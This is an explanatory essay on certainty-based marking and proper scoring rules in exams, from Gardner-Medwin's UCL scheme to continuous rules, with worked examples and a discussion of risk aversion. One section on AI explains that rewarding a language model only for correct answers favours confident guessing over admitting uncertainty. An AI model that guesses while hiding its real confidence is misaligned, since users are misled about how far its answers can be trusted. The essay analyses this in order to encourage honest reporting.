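# Certainty-based marking in exams and what it shows about rewarding honest confidence

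## How certainty-based marking works and where it came from

Certainty-based marking is a way of marking exams in which the mark for an answer depends on whether it is right and how sure the student said they were. Students give a confidence report with each answer, stating either a level of confidence or a probability that the answer is correct. Greater confidence raises the mark for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. An ordinary test gives the same mark to a student who knew the answer and one who guessed it. Older writing uses other names for the method, including confidence-based marking, confidence marking and confidence testing.

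### One question under the UCL scheme

The best-known version began at University College London (UCL) in 1994. The physiologist Gardner-Medwin designed it and set out the marks in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (1995) as follows.

| Level chosen | Mark if right | Mark if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (mid) | 2 | -2 |
| 3 (high) | 3 | -6 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

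Suppose a medical student is asked whether it is true or false that the pulmonary artery carries oxygen-rich blood. She correctly answers "false", but she only vaguely remembers the lecture and puts her chance of being right at 75%. She must now choose a certainty level. Over many such answers, level 1 would earn her an average of 0.75 marks. Level 2 would earn 1 mark, since she would gain 2 three times out of four and lose 2 once. Level 3 would earn 0.75 again, since she would gain 3 three times out of four but lose 6 once. Her best choice is level 2.

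Gardner-Medwin's general rule for his students was to choose level 1 if their chance of being right was below 67%, level 3 if it was above 80%, and level 2 in between. A student who follows these thresholds cannot expect to gain by overstating or understating her confidence, which makes this a proper marking scheme. The three levels also suit true/false questions well because they only need to cover chances from 50% to 100%. A student who thought her answer had less than a 50% chance of being right would switch to the other one.

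A student never gains by leaving a question blank, because at level 1 a right answer earns a mark and a wrong one loses nothing. Thinking about confidence sometimes leads people to doubt their answer. In the first computer version, a student who had doubts could enter -1 instead of a confidence level and answer the question again. Once she entered a valid level, the program immediately showed her whether she was right and how many marks she had.

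### Why the levels are numbers

Students choose a numbered level of certainty rather than a word such as "guess", "fairly sure" or "certain". *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin's survey of the first ten years at UCL, rejects such words because they mean different things to different people and in different contexts. The number of a level is also the mark for a right answer at that level, so students can see what they stand to gain and lose without interpreting anything.

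Much of the evidence that people understand expressions of certainty differently comes from Dieudonné Leclercq, an education researcher at the University of Liège in Belgium. Leclercq (2015), in *Degrés de certitude dans l'évaluation pédagogique*, reproduces data that J. M. Fabre published in 1993. Fabre had 143 people place French phrases on a scale of certainty from 0 to 10. They put *je pense que* ("I think that") anywhere from 1 to 10, with an average of 6.3. *Je suis sûr que* ("I am sure that") averaged 9.3, with much less scatter. Leclercq also ran two experiments in which people turned phrases such as "sure" and "very sure" into percentages. In *Une mata-analyse des degrés de certitude exprimés en mots*, Leclercq (2017) reports that the range of translations for a single phrase was most often 40 percentage points wide. That paper also reviews the literature, but Leclercq openly chose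 the studies he found most damning, coining "mata-analysis" from the Spanish *matar*, to kill. The review therefore cannot show how large the problem is on average. Still, an examiner who attaches penalties to words would need almost no variation in how people understand them, and both data sets show far more than that.

Practice has been less strict than the principle. *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) describes clinical seminars at Imperial College in which teachers tied the levels to phrases such as "would be willing to proceed on this basis". Such phrases at least refer to an action, which arguably leaves less room for interpretation than "sure" does.

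### From confidence weighting to the Moodle quiz

The idea is almost a century old. In *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests*, a report for the American testing organisation ETS, Echternacht (1971) traced it to a method of the psychologist Kate Hevner from some forty years earlier. Echternacht distinguished two kinds of confidence testing. In confidence weighting, the student picks an answer and says how certain she is of it. In probabilistic testing, she assigns probabilities to the possible answers.

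The second family developed in the 1960s, when several researchers applied decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to exams. One was the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who understood probability as a person's degree of belief. Leclercq and Poumay (2004), in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, quote his case for the new tests: "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible". According to Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, de Finetti and van Naerssen in Europe, Toda in Japan and Roby in the United States had each independently found scoring methods under which a person does best if, and only if, she states her probabilities honestly.

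*Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966), partly funded by the US Air Force, drew this work together. It derived the condition that a scoring system must meet for questions with two possible answers, and gave a method for generating a practically endless supply of such systems. Probabilities appealed to testers because they could provide more information. Massengill and Shuford pointed out that a multiple-choice answer is one of a handful of possible responses, whereas a probability can take almost any value. They expected "a revolution in psychometrics", the science of mental measurement.

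Leclercq and Poumay report that interest in confidence marking rose in the 1970s and then declined, and they blame the decline on unclear definitions and a shortage of workable instruments. Several reviews of the research between 1971 and 1989 were pessimistic. The last, by Frary, found that contradictory results were the most typical feature of the field. What seemed to work in one setting failed in another, or failed when someone tried it again. Leclercq partly blames verbal scales and the choice of marking scheme.

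Leclercq began using the method in Belgium in 1971, and his *Confidence marking, its use in testing* (1982) reviewed it in more than a hundred pages. He tried scales of four and then seven zones before settling in 1999 on six values: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. He chose so few because untrained adults in his studies could hardly distinguish more than about seven degrees of certainty reliably. Unlike the London scheme, the one Leclercq and Poumay use at Liège gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for a wrong one, whatever confidence the student stated. It then converts the total to a scale of 20 and adds up to three bonus points for students whose confidence reports over the whole test meet certain standards, so these reports can raise a student's total but never lower it.

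The London project started from teachers' needs. Several physiology departments shared a computer system for practice questions, and Gardner-Medwin built the three levels into it because he wanted students to ask themselves how they knew an answer. By 2006, Gardner-Medwin and Curtin report, students at more than 30 British universities were using the system from campus computers, although teaching staff elsewhere had been slow to take it up. The same marks later became an option in the quiz tool of Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses. Moodle's help page, *Using certainty-based marking*, credits Gardner-Medwin and repeats his objection to words like "sure", although its own table describes level 3 as "Quite sure". After a quiz, the software shows students what percentage of their answers were right at each level and warns those who tend to over- or underestimate themselves.

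Teachers use certainty-based marking in subjects including medicine, law, foreign languages and engineering, but simply counting right answers remains more common (Karlsson and Lunander, 2025, *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*).

### Honest reports and accurate reports

Karlsson and Lunander distinguish three probabilities that people conflate in everyday talk about confidence. The reported probability is the one the student states, and the perceived probability is the one she actually believes. They define the true probability by imagining a large bank of questions and taking the share she would get right among all those on which she feels, say, 70% sure.

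A student's confidence report is honest if it matches the probability she thinks her answer has of being correct, and accurate if it matches the true probability. Calibration is accuracy over a set of answers. If a student is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

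The invented results below show how a student can have one of these qualities without another. Four students each answer 20 questions and get 14 right. Each student chooses the UCL level that fits the stated percentage.

| Student | Answers | Believed chance | Stated chance | Number right | UCL marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 70% | 70% | 14 | 16 |
| Ben | 10 | 90% | 90% | 9 | 21 |
| Ben | 10 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
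| Chloe | 10 | 100% | 100% | 9 | 21 |
| Chloe | 10 | 85% | 85% | 5 | -15 |
| Dan | 10 | 100% | 90% | 9 | 21 |
| Dan | 10 | 85% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

Ana is honest and perfectly calibrated, but she has no discrimination because she cannot tell her good answers from her bad ones. She gets 16 marks. Ben is also honest and calibrated, but he can tell his good answers from his bad ones, so he gets 26. Chloe is as honest as Ben. She sees that her second ten answers are shakier than her first ten, but she still badly overrates the second ten and gets 6 marks. Dan has exactly the same beliefs as Chloe but reports less confidence than he has. His reports are dishonest but happen to be accurate, so he gets 26 marks, the same as Ben.

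An examiner sees only the last three columns, in which Ben and Dan are identical. Exam records alone can therefore show whether confidence reports were accurate, but not whether they were honest. Dan's case also shows that a proper marking scheme makes honesty the best choice only as judged by the student's own beliefs. He believed he had an 85% chance of being right on each of the second ten answers, so he should have expected to average 1.65 marks at level 3 and only 0.85 at level 1. Understating his confidence gained him marks only because his beliefs were wrong.

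Researchers measure these qualities in several ways. One simple check on calibration is to subtract the percentage of right answers from the average stated confidence. The result is 0 for Ana and Ben, while Chloe's confidence is 22.5 points too high. Leclercq and Poumay warn that a perfect 0 may hide large errors in both directions, just as a man who always turns up half an hour early or half an hour late can claim to be punctual "on average". They measure discrimination by subtracting the average confidence on wrong answers from the average confidence on right ones. Ana scores 0 and Ben scores 19. Chloe sorts her answers into the same two groups as Ben, but her confidence differs less between them, so she scores 7.

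### Practice tests, exams and negative marking

UCL first used the scheme only for practice (formative) tests, which students took alone if they wished, and the software collected their answers anonymously. Losing 6 marks in a practice test may be a shock, but it has no other consequence. Since 2001 UCL has also used the scheme for parts of the medical exams that count towards results (summative tests), with the same marks but on machine-read cards. With more at stake, a student who readily gambles on level 3 at home may well be more cautious in the exam hall. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin add that examiners who reuse published questions run a greater risk under this scheme, because students who have seen a question before have good reason to be sure of the answer.

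Certainty-based marking is easy to confuse with negative marking, in which a wrong answer loses a fixed amount, a blank scores zero and students don't report their confidence. In the standard form of negative marking, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1/(*k* - 1) points, where *k* is the number of options, so blind guessing averages zero. The deduction is a full point on a true/false question and a third of a point on a question with four options. Level 2 of the UCL scheme is equivalent to negative marking for true/false questions with all the marks doubled, and Gardner-Medwin noted that UCL's medical exams already used that kind of marking.

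Under negative marking, a student can express doubt only by leaving a question blank, which is a poor strategy if she wants the highest average score. Massengill and Shuford found that a student with any partial knowledge expects to gain by answering, while a student with none expects to lose nothing. They concluded that the usual measures against guessing do not penalise it. Negative marking also does not distinguish degrees of confidence among students who answer, since a student who is 60% sure faces the same gain and loss as one who is 99% sure.

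### The same problem in artificial intelligence

Developers of artificial intelligence face a version of the examiner's problem. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text until it can plausibly continue a passage, which also lets it answer questions in ordinary sentences. Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning. A person or another program grades each of the model's answers with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of answer that earned high rewards.

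A conventional exam gives 1 mark for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and Massengill and Shuford advised people taking such exams never to skip a question. The same scoring can be used as the reward for training a model. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, an answer earns 0.3 on average and "I do not know" earns 0. Training on this reward therefore favours guessing, even when the chance of being right is only 1%.

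If a model is rewarded only for correctness, the same answer earns the same reward whether the model adds "I am certain" or "I am 30% sure", so the reward does not train it to state its actual chance of being right. The model may keep some habit of voicing doubt from its earlier training, but the reward does nothing to preserve that habit.

If the UCL marks were used as a training reward, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would still earn 0.3 on average at level 1, but it would lose an average of 3.3 at level 3. A reward like this, which depends on both whether the answer is correct and the confidence the model states, is a confidence reward.

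## Which marking schemes make honesty the best strategy

Under a proper marking scheme, a student gets her highest expected mark when she reports how confident she actually is, whatever her level of confidence. Her expected mark is the average she would get over many answers given with the same confidence. It is calculated by multiplying each possible mark by its probability and adding the results.

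### Expected marks at the three UCL levels

Suppose a student thinks her answer has a probability *p* of being right, and so a probability 1 - *p* of being wrong. The UCL marks then give her these expected marks:

- Level 1: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 - *p*) = *p*
- Level 2: 2 × *p* - 2 × (1 - *p*) = 4*p* - 2
- Level 3: 3 × *p* - 6 × (1 - *p*) = 9*p* - 6

On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each level's expected mark is a straight line, and the line for a higher level starts lower and rises more steeply. The lines for levels 1 and 2 cross where *p* = 4*p* - 2, at *p* = 2/3. Those for levels 2 and 3 cross where 4*p* - 2 = 9*p* - 6, at *p* = 4/5. These crossings are the thresholds of 67% and 80% that Gardner-Medwin gave his students. A student who wants as many marks as possible picks the level whose line is highest at her own value of *p*.

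| Believed chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Cost of the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | -1.50 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | -0.60 | 1.20 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Students can misreport their confidence and lose very little. A student who is 75% sure loses only a quarter of a mark on average by choosing level 1 or level 3 instead of level 2. At exactly 80%, levels 2 and 3 give the same average mark. The average loss becomes large only when a student's confidence is far from the thresholds, and it reaches two marks for a student who chooses level 3 when 50% sure or level 1 when certain.

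Even when a scheme is proper, a lucky student may get a higher total over a whole exam by overstating her confidence. Suppose she answers 100 questions and has a 75% chance of being right on each. She can expect 100 marks if she always chooses level 2 and 75 if she always chooses level 3, a difference of a quarter of a mark per question. But if she gets 81 or more right, which will happen about one time in ten, level 3 gives her the higher total.

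The highest line at each point is also a benchmark for discrimination. A student who is right 80% of the time and always uses the same level can average at most 1.2 marks. To do better, she has to use a higher level for her more reliable answers than for the others. In Moodle's example, a student with 80% of answers right averages 1.5 marks, which is 0.3 above the benchmark. Multiplying this by a conversion factor of 10% gives a bonus of 3 percentage points and a final score of 83%. Her choice of levels affects the bonus only through her average mark, so the conversion doesn't change her best strategy.

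### Schemes in which a level is never worth choosing

A scheme can easily look like the UCL one but fail to reward honesty. Gardner-Medwin criticises a version that awards 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and deducts the same number for a wrong one. The expected marks are 2*p* - 1, 4*p* - 2 and 6*p* - 3. The second is twice the first and the third is three times the first, so all three lines cross at *p* = 0.5, where they equal zero.

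A student should leave the question blank if she is less than 50% sure of her answer and choose level 3 if she is more than 50% sure, even at 51%. If she is 60% sure, she can expect 0.6 marks at level 3 but only 0.2 at level 1. Gardner-Medwin objects that such a scheme penalises students who use the lower levels, perhaps because a teacher advised them to, and favours those who are brash or have worked out the best strategy. He adds that the scheme could not stay in use once students knew that strategy.

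Gardner-Medwin attributes this scheme to a paper by Davies, a computer scientist at the University of Glamorgan in Wales. But Davies explains in *There's no Confidence in Multiple-Choice Testing* that he had planned to use these marks and changed them after talking to his class. He instead awarded 4, 2 and 1 marks for right answers given as "very confident", "fairly confident" and "not confident", and deducted 2, 1 and 0 for wrong ones. The students had asked for a larger reward for people who knew the answer and no deduction for people who admitted they were unsure.

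The new marks were still improper, though those requests sound reasonable. The top level doubles both the gain and the loss of the middle level, so if the middle level's expected mark is positive, the top level's is twice as high. If it isn't positive, the bottom level is better because it carries no risk. The middle level is therefore never the best choice, and a student should switch straight from "not confident" to "very confident" once her chance of being right passes 40%.

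Davies's students still chose "fairly confident", the middle level, for 22% of their answers, and 58% of those answers were right. They earned an average of 0.74 marks on each, when the same answers at the top level would have earned 1.48. They had to state their confidence before they saw the options, so they may have thought their chances were lower than 58%. But the middle level was never the best choice, whatever they thought their chances were. Davies noticed that some students did not realise they were losing marks by not choosing "very confident".

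He then re-marked the test under four other schemes and compared the averages with the previous year's, because the class did not want to be worse off than earlier students. None of the five schemes ever makes the middle level the best choice. Re-marking can keep the average close to last year's, but it cannot show what students would have reported if they had known the new marks in advance.

### Confidence levels as stacked bets

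It is easier to see why the UCL scheme works and these others do not if we treat each step up in certainty as an extra bet. At level 1, a student gets 1 mark if she is right and loses nothing if she is wrong. Moving up to level 2 adds a bet that wins 1 more mark or loses 2, and moving up to level 3 adds another that wins 1 more mark or loses 4. At level 3, she therefore gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 marks for a right answer and loses 2 + 4 = 6 for a wrong one.

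If a student has a chance *p* of being right, a bet that wins *g* marks or loses *l* marks breaks even when *p* × *g* = (1 - *p*) × *l*, which means *p* = *l*/(*g* + *l*). The bet of 1 against 2 breaks even at 2/3 and the bet of 1 against 4 at 4/5, the same thresholds as before. A student should keep adding bets as long as her chance of being right is above the next bet's break-even point.

An examiner can therefore test any scheme by checking that each bet has a higher break-even point than the one before it. If all the break-even points are equal, a student should take either every bet or none. If a later bet has a lower break-even point than an earlier one, anyone willing to take the earlier bet should take the later one too, so nobody should stop between them.

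| Scheme | Marks if right | Marks if wrong | Break-even point of each step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | 1, 2, 3 | 0, -2, -6 | 67%, 80% |
| UCL trial version | 1, 2, 3 | 0, -1, -4 | 50%, 75% |
| Hassmén and Hunt | 20, 54, 74, 94, 100 | 10, -8, -32, -64, -120 | 35%, 55%, 62%, 90% |
| Equal gains and losses | 1, 2, 3 | -1, -2, -3 | 50%, 50% |
| Davies's test | 1, 2, 4 | 0, -1, -2 | 50%, 33% |

The top three schemes in the table are proper and the other two are not. Gardner-Medwin tried the version with smaller penalties on questions with more than two options, where a student's preferred answer may have well under a 50% chance of being right. That version's thresholds divide the 0% to 100% range more evenly. However, more than 10,000 answers from fairly inexperienced users suggested that people's instinctive choice of level fitted the original thresholds better. Using two sets of marks for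 different types of question would also have complicated the system.

Hassmén and Hunt's 1994 scheme of five levels also passes the test, but few people could remember ten such marks. Gardner-Medwin notes that some people have promoted the scheme without telling students the marks at all. A student who doesn't know the marks cannot work out which level suits her belief, so a proper scheme does not help her.

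An examiner can multiply all the marks by the same positive number without changing any threshold. If a teacher gives a Moodle question double weight, a student loses 12 marks instead of 6 for a confident error, but level 3 still becomes the best choice at 80%. The documentation still advises against unequal weights because they make the feedback hard to interpret.

### From three levels to a continuous scale

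Honest students who are 81% and 99% sure both choose level 3, so the UCL scheme does not distinguish between them. The scheme is proper because no other level would give either student a better expected mark. A strictly proper scheme also gives every report other than the student's exact belief a lower expected mark, which requires a scale with more than three points.

A decision at a single threshold shows only which side of it a belief lies on. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) compared formulas for combining two people's probabilities into one. Given reports of 30% and 80%, the formulas returned values from 55% to 86%, yet four of them led to the same decision at a threshold of 50%. An examiner who checked only those decisions could not tell the four apart.

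Each extra bet in the stack adds a threshold and so shows the student's belief more precisely. In the limit, there is a tiny bet at every probability between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out Schervish's 1989 result that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of single-threshold rules. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, the mixture is strictly proper. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to the 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues on admissible scoring systems, which Schervish later generalised.

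Suppose a student states a probability *r* that her answer is right. If she raises *r* slightly, she gains a little more for a right answer and loses a little more for a wrong one. For honesty to be the best strategy, this small bet must break even exactly when her belief equals *r*, so the extra loss must be *r*/(1 - *r*) times the extra gain. This ratio is the odds that she is right: 1 at 50%, 4 at 80% and 99 at 99%. The top bet in the UCL scheme follows the same rule, since it risks 4 marks to win 1 and breaks even at 80%.

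The quadratic rule is one way to meet the condition. It gives 2*r* - *r*² marks for a right answer and -*r*² for a wrong one. A student with belief *p* can then expect:

*p* × (2*r* - *r*²) - (1 - *p*) × *r*² = 2*pr* - *r*² = *p*² - (*r* - *p*)²

Once she has chosen her answer, she can't change *p*², so she does best by stating *r* = *p*, which makes the other part zero. A misreport lowers her expected mark by the square of its size, so small misreports lose her almost nothing, as in the UCL scheme. An error of 10 percentage points loses 0.01 marks, and one of 30 points loses 0.09.

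This rule is closely related to the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better, so the rule subtracts the score, then adds 1 mark if the answer is right. An exam needs the extra mark because without it, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence would do as well as a right answer given with 100%, and a student could get a perfect result by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence. The extra mark rewards finding the right answer without changing the best confidence to report for whichever answer she gives.

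The logarithmic rule gives ln *r* for a right answer and ln(1 - *r*) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. These marks are never positive, but an examiner can add a constant to all of them. A small rise in *r* raises the mark for a right answer in proportion to 1/*r* and lowers the mark for a wrong one in proportion to 1/(1 - *r*). The ratio of loss to gain is again *r*/(1 - *r*), so honesty is the best strategy. Unlike the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule has no maximum penalty, because ln(1 - *r*) falls towards minus infinity as *r* approaches 100%.

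Gardner-Medwin pointed out that the UCL marks approximately follow this rule on true/false questions. The middle of each confidence band is about 58% for level 1, 73% for level 2 and 90% for level 3. A student who answers at level 3 therefore gives the truth a probability of about 90% if the answer is right and 10% if it is wrong. If *q* is the probability given to the truth, the formula 3.4 + 4.1 × ln *q* produces 1.2, 2.1 and 3.0 for right answers at levels 1, 2 and 3, and the actual marks are 1, 2 and 3. For wrong answers it produces -0.2, -2.0 and -6.0, and the actual marks are 0, -2 and -6.

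*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains continuous rules with a graph much like the one for the UCL scheme, except that an honest student's expected mark follows a smooth curve that bends upwards instead of three straight pieces. Each possible report is a straight line that touches the curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. For the quadratic rule, the curve is *p*², and a report of 70% is the line 1.4*p* - 0.49, which touches the curve at *p* = 0.7. The line's value at *p* = 1 is the mark for a right answer, 0.91, and its value at *p* = 0 is the mark for a wrong one, -0.49. An examiner could use any curve that bends upwards throughout to find the marks for a strictly proper scheme in this way.

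Strictly proper rules differ in the size of the bet they place at each probability threshold, meaning its possible gain plus its possible loss. The quadratic rule places equal bets at every threshold. The logarithmic rule places bets in proportion to 1/(*r*(1 - *r*)), where *r* is the threshold. This is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%, so the rule penalises being nearly certain and wrong especially heavily. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, makes the general point that a rule is strictly proper as long as every threshold has some weight, and that the weights only determine which mistakes are penalised most.

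An examiner therefore cannot choose a rule just by asking whether it makes honesty the best strategy. The choice may still affect results, since *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* notes that different proper rules quite often rank the same forecasts differently. Two classmates could swap places if the examiner switched from one such rule to another.

### A scheme that pays the stated probability

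Most of these formulas would be hard to explain in an exam hall. In 2025, Karlsson and Lunander of Örebro University in Sweden looked for a continuous scheme with a simple reward for right answers, equal to the probability the student states. A student who says 70% and is right gets 0.70 marks.

Suppose a student who claims to be 70% certain gains 0.70 marks if she is right and loses 0.70 if she is wrong. Ben-Simon and colleagues used such a scheme in a study published in 1997, but Karlsson and Lunander point out that it does not make honesty the best strategy. If *p* is her chance of being right and *r* is the certainty she claims, her expected mark is (2*p* - 1) × *r*, so she should claim 100% whenever *p* is above 50%. This is a continuous version of the scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3.

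Karlsson and Lunander instead left the penalty open and worked out what it had to be. Let *f*(*r*) be the mark for a wrong answer. The expected mark is:

*p* × *r* + (1 - *p*) × *f*(*r*)

At the best report, a tiny change in *r* makes no difference to the expected mark, so the slope of this expression must be zero. The slope is *p* + (1 - *p*) × *f*′(*r*), where *f*′(*r*) is the slope of the penalty. For the best report to be *r* = *p*, the penalty must have the slope:

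*f*′(*r*) = -*r*/(1 - *r*)

This is the odds condition again, with a constant gain of 1. Adding up the slopes (integration, in calculus) gives the penalty itself:

*f*(*r*) = *r* + ln(1 - *r*) + *C*

The constant *C* raises or lowers all the penalties together. Karlsson and Lunander chose it so that a student who knows nothing, and says so, expects zero. On a question with *k* options, her chance of being right is 1/*k*, so *C* = ln(*k*/(*k* - 1)) - 1/(*k* - 1). With four options, *C* is about -0.05. They also checked that the solution is a maximum, because the slope of the expected mark falls as *r* passes *p*.

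With four options, their scheme gives these marks:

| Stated probability | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark if *p* equals the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | -0.08 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | -0.24 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.70 | -0.55 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.80 | -0.86 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.90 | -1.45 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.95 | -2.09 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.99 | -3.66 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | -5.00 | 1.00 |

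The formula fails at 100%, where ln(1 - *r*) goes to minus infinity. The reward rises by 0.01 marks for each percentage point of claimed certainty, even near the top. A student who is almost certain is very unlikely to incur the penalty, so only a very steep rise in the penalty can stop her from claiming slightly more certainty than she has. Without a cap, a wrong answer would lose 5.95 marks at 99.9% and 8.26 at 99.99%. The quadratic rule avoids this because its reward levels off near the top, so students gain less and less by exaggerating, and the penalty never has to exceed 1.

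No examiner can deduct an infinite number of marks, so Karlsson and Lunander allowed only whole percentages and set a separate penalty for 100%. They wanted a student who is 99% sure to prefer stating 99% to stating 100%. With four options, the penalty at 100% must then exceed 3.66 + 0.99 = 4.65 marks, which they rounded up to 5. The same penalty works for questions with two or three options.

The cap creates one last bet, the move from 99% to 100%, which gains a student an extra 0.01 marks if she is right and loses her an extra 1.34 if she is wrong. With four options, this bet breaks even at about 99.26%. A student who is more certain than that maximises her expected mark by claiming 100%, even if her belief is 99.3%, which she might otherwise round down to 99%. Karlsson and Lunander therefore treated a report of 100% as 99.63% in their analysis, the middle of the range from 99.26% to 100%.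 This loses a little precision, which seems acceptable for a usable scheme.

Even with the cap, claiming false certainty sharply lowers a student's expected mark. A student with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.47 marks if she states 80% and 0.43 if she states 90%, but she expects to lose 0.20 if she states 100%. Understating confidence lowers the expected mark less. With a 90% chance of being right, she expects 0.67 marks for stating 90%, 0.63 for stating 80% and still 0.50 for stating 60%.

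Karlsson and Lunander use the true probability in their derivation but accept that a student can only act on the probability she perceives. If she believes she has an 80% chance of being right when it is really 90%, her best choice given that belief is to report 80%, and she will average 0.63 marks instead of 0.67.

Karlsson and Lunander's scheme also rewards partial knowledge differently from negative marking. With four options, both give an average of 0 for a pure guess and 1 for perfect knowledge. Under negative marking, each percentage point added to a student's chance of being right is worth about 0.013 marks. Under their scheme, an honest and accurate student gains only 0.003 marks by improving from 25% to 26%, but 0.056 by improving from 99% to 100%. They leave examiners to decide whether reliable knowledge deserves that much extra weight. Any strictly proper scheme will have some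 of this effect, because its curve of expected marks must bend upwards.

### What the mathematics assumes

Gardner-Medwin and Curtin state that correct reporting of certainty is always the best strategy for maximising the expected score. The mathematics supports this claim on three assumptions about the student:

- She wants the highest expected mark. She does not mind how much her marks vary around that average, and has no other target. Karlsson and Lunander note that a pass mark could change her goal, since she might then prefer whichever reports give her the best chance of passing.
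- She has a belief about her chance of being right before she reports it. She need not think of it as a percentage, but it must be definite enough for her to compare the levels. If thinking about her confidence makes her change her answer, her final report should match her belief about the new answer.
- Her report affects her only through the mark. She gets no satisfaction from appearing confident, and nobody uses the report to make another decision she cares about.

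The last assumption is easy to overlook, because a teacher may well want to act on what students report. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) discusses a case where someone asks an expert how several decisions would turn out, then uses the answers to choose one. The outcome can test only the expert's report about that decision, and an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer makes her truthful.

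Suppose an adviser thinks that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has 5%. Her client will adopt whichever plan she rates higher, and will pay her more the lower her Brier score on that plan. If she is honest, the client adopts A, and her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she claims that A has no chance, the client adopts B, and her honest 5% for B has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. She can expect more money by lying because the client will never find out how A would have gone.

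The calculations also assume that every answer is simply right or wrong. Moodle allows partly correct answers and multiplies the usual mark for a right answer by the fraction of credit. An answer worth half credit therefore earns 0.5 marks at level 1, 1 at level 2 and 1.5 at level 3, with no penalty at any level. A student who knows her answer is only half right gets the most marks by claiming the highest certainty, which teachers presumably don't intend. The documentation advises teachers to use partial credit sparingly, though mainly to avoid confusing students.

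## Why students may misreport under a proper scheme

Under a proper scheme, a student who wants the highest expected mark does best by reporting her certainty honestly. But a student who prefers a safe mark to a gamble with a higher expected mark, or who only needs to pass, may have good reason to misreport it, even if she knows exactly how likely she is to be right.

### Risk aversion on a single question

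Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, a formula for how much a person values each possible result. For a risk-averse student, each extra mark adds less value than the one before, and she picks the option with the highest average utility rather than the highest average mark. Suppose her utility from *x* marks on a question is -exp(-0.2*x*). The numbers are all negative, but they rise towards zero as her marks increase:

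| Marks | -6 | -2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | -3.32 | -1.49 | -1.00 | -0.82 | -0.67 | -0.55 |

This is fairly mild risk aversion. Offered an even chance of 2 marks or nothing, the student would settle for 0.9 marks for certain. But it raises the UCL thresholds well above 67% and 80%. Going from level 1 to level 2 means a right answer earns 2 marks instead of 1, which adds 0.15 to her utility, and a wrong one earns -2 instead of 0, which takes away 0.49. She breaks even when her chance of being right is 0.49/(0.15 + 0.49), or about 77%. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds 0.12 if she is right and takes away 1.83 if she is wrong, so she breaks even at 1.83/(0.12 + 1.83), or about 94%.

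A student with this utility who is 90% sure chooses level 2. She averages 1.6 marks per answer, when level 3 would have given her 2.1. Over 100 such answers, she scores about 160 marks, while a classmate who knows as much but doesn't mind risk scores about 210. In the exam records, about 90% of her level 2 answers are right, which looks like underconfidence even though her beliefs were accurate.

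Some people worry that the scheme disadvantages diffident or risk-averse students. Gardner-Medwin argues that an underconfident student's expectations don't match her performance, and that she should learn this from feedback and correct it. His argument addresses diffidence, which is a mistaken belief. The student above has no mistaken belief to correct, although feedback could still show her how many marks she loses by being cautious.

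The problem affects continuous scales too. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* that proper scoring rules, as traditionally used, are valid only for people who maximise expected value. When researchers pay people a quadratic score for forecasting an event, risk aversion pulls the reports towards 50%, because a forecaster who says 50% gets the same score whatever happens. In an exam, a correct answer also earns marks for being correct, so the safest report is usually the lowest one on the scale.

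### One question or the whole exam

Risk aversion of this kind should almost disappear in a long exam if students care about their total. *Shut Up And Guess*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes an exam of 150 true/false questions that gives 1 mark for a right answer, deducts half a mark for a wrong one and gives nothing for "don't know". Suppose a student has no idea about 50 of the questions. Each guess has an even chance of losing her half a mark, but if she guesses all 50, she gains 12.5 marks on average. The chance that she ends up with fewer marks than if she had answered "don't know" to all 50 is about 1 in 130.

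The UCL exams are longer still. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams with 250 to 300 true/false questions each. In a 250-question exam, the total can range from -1,500 to 750, and one answer can change it by at most 9 marks (from -6 to 3). Any smooth utility curve is almost straight over such a small part of the range.

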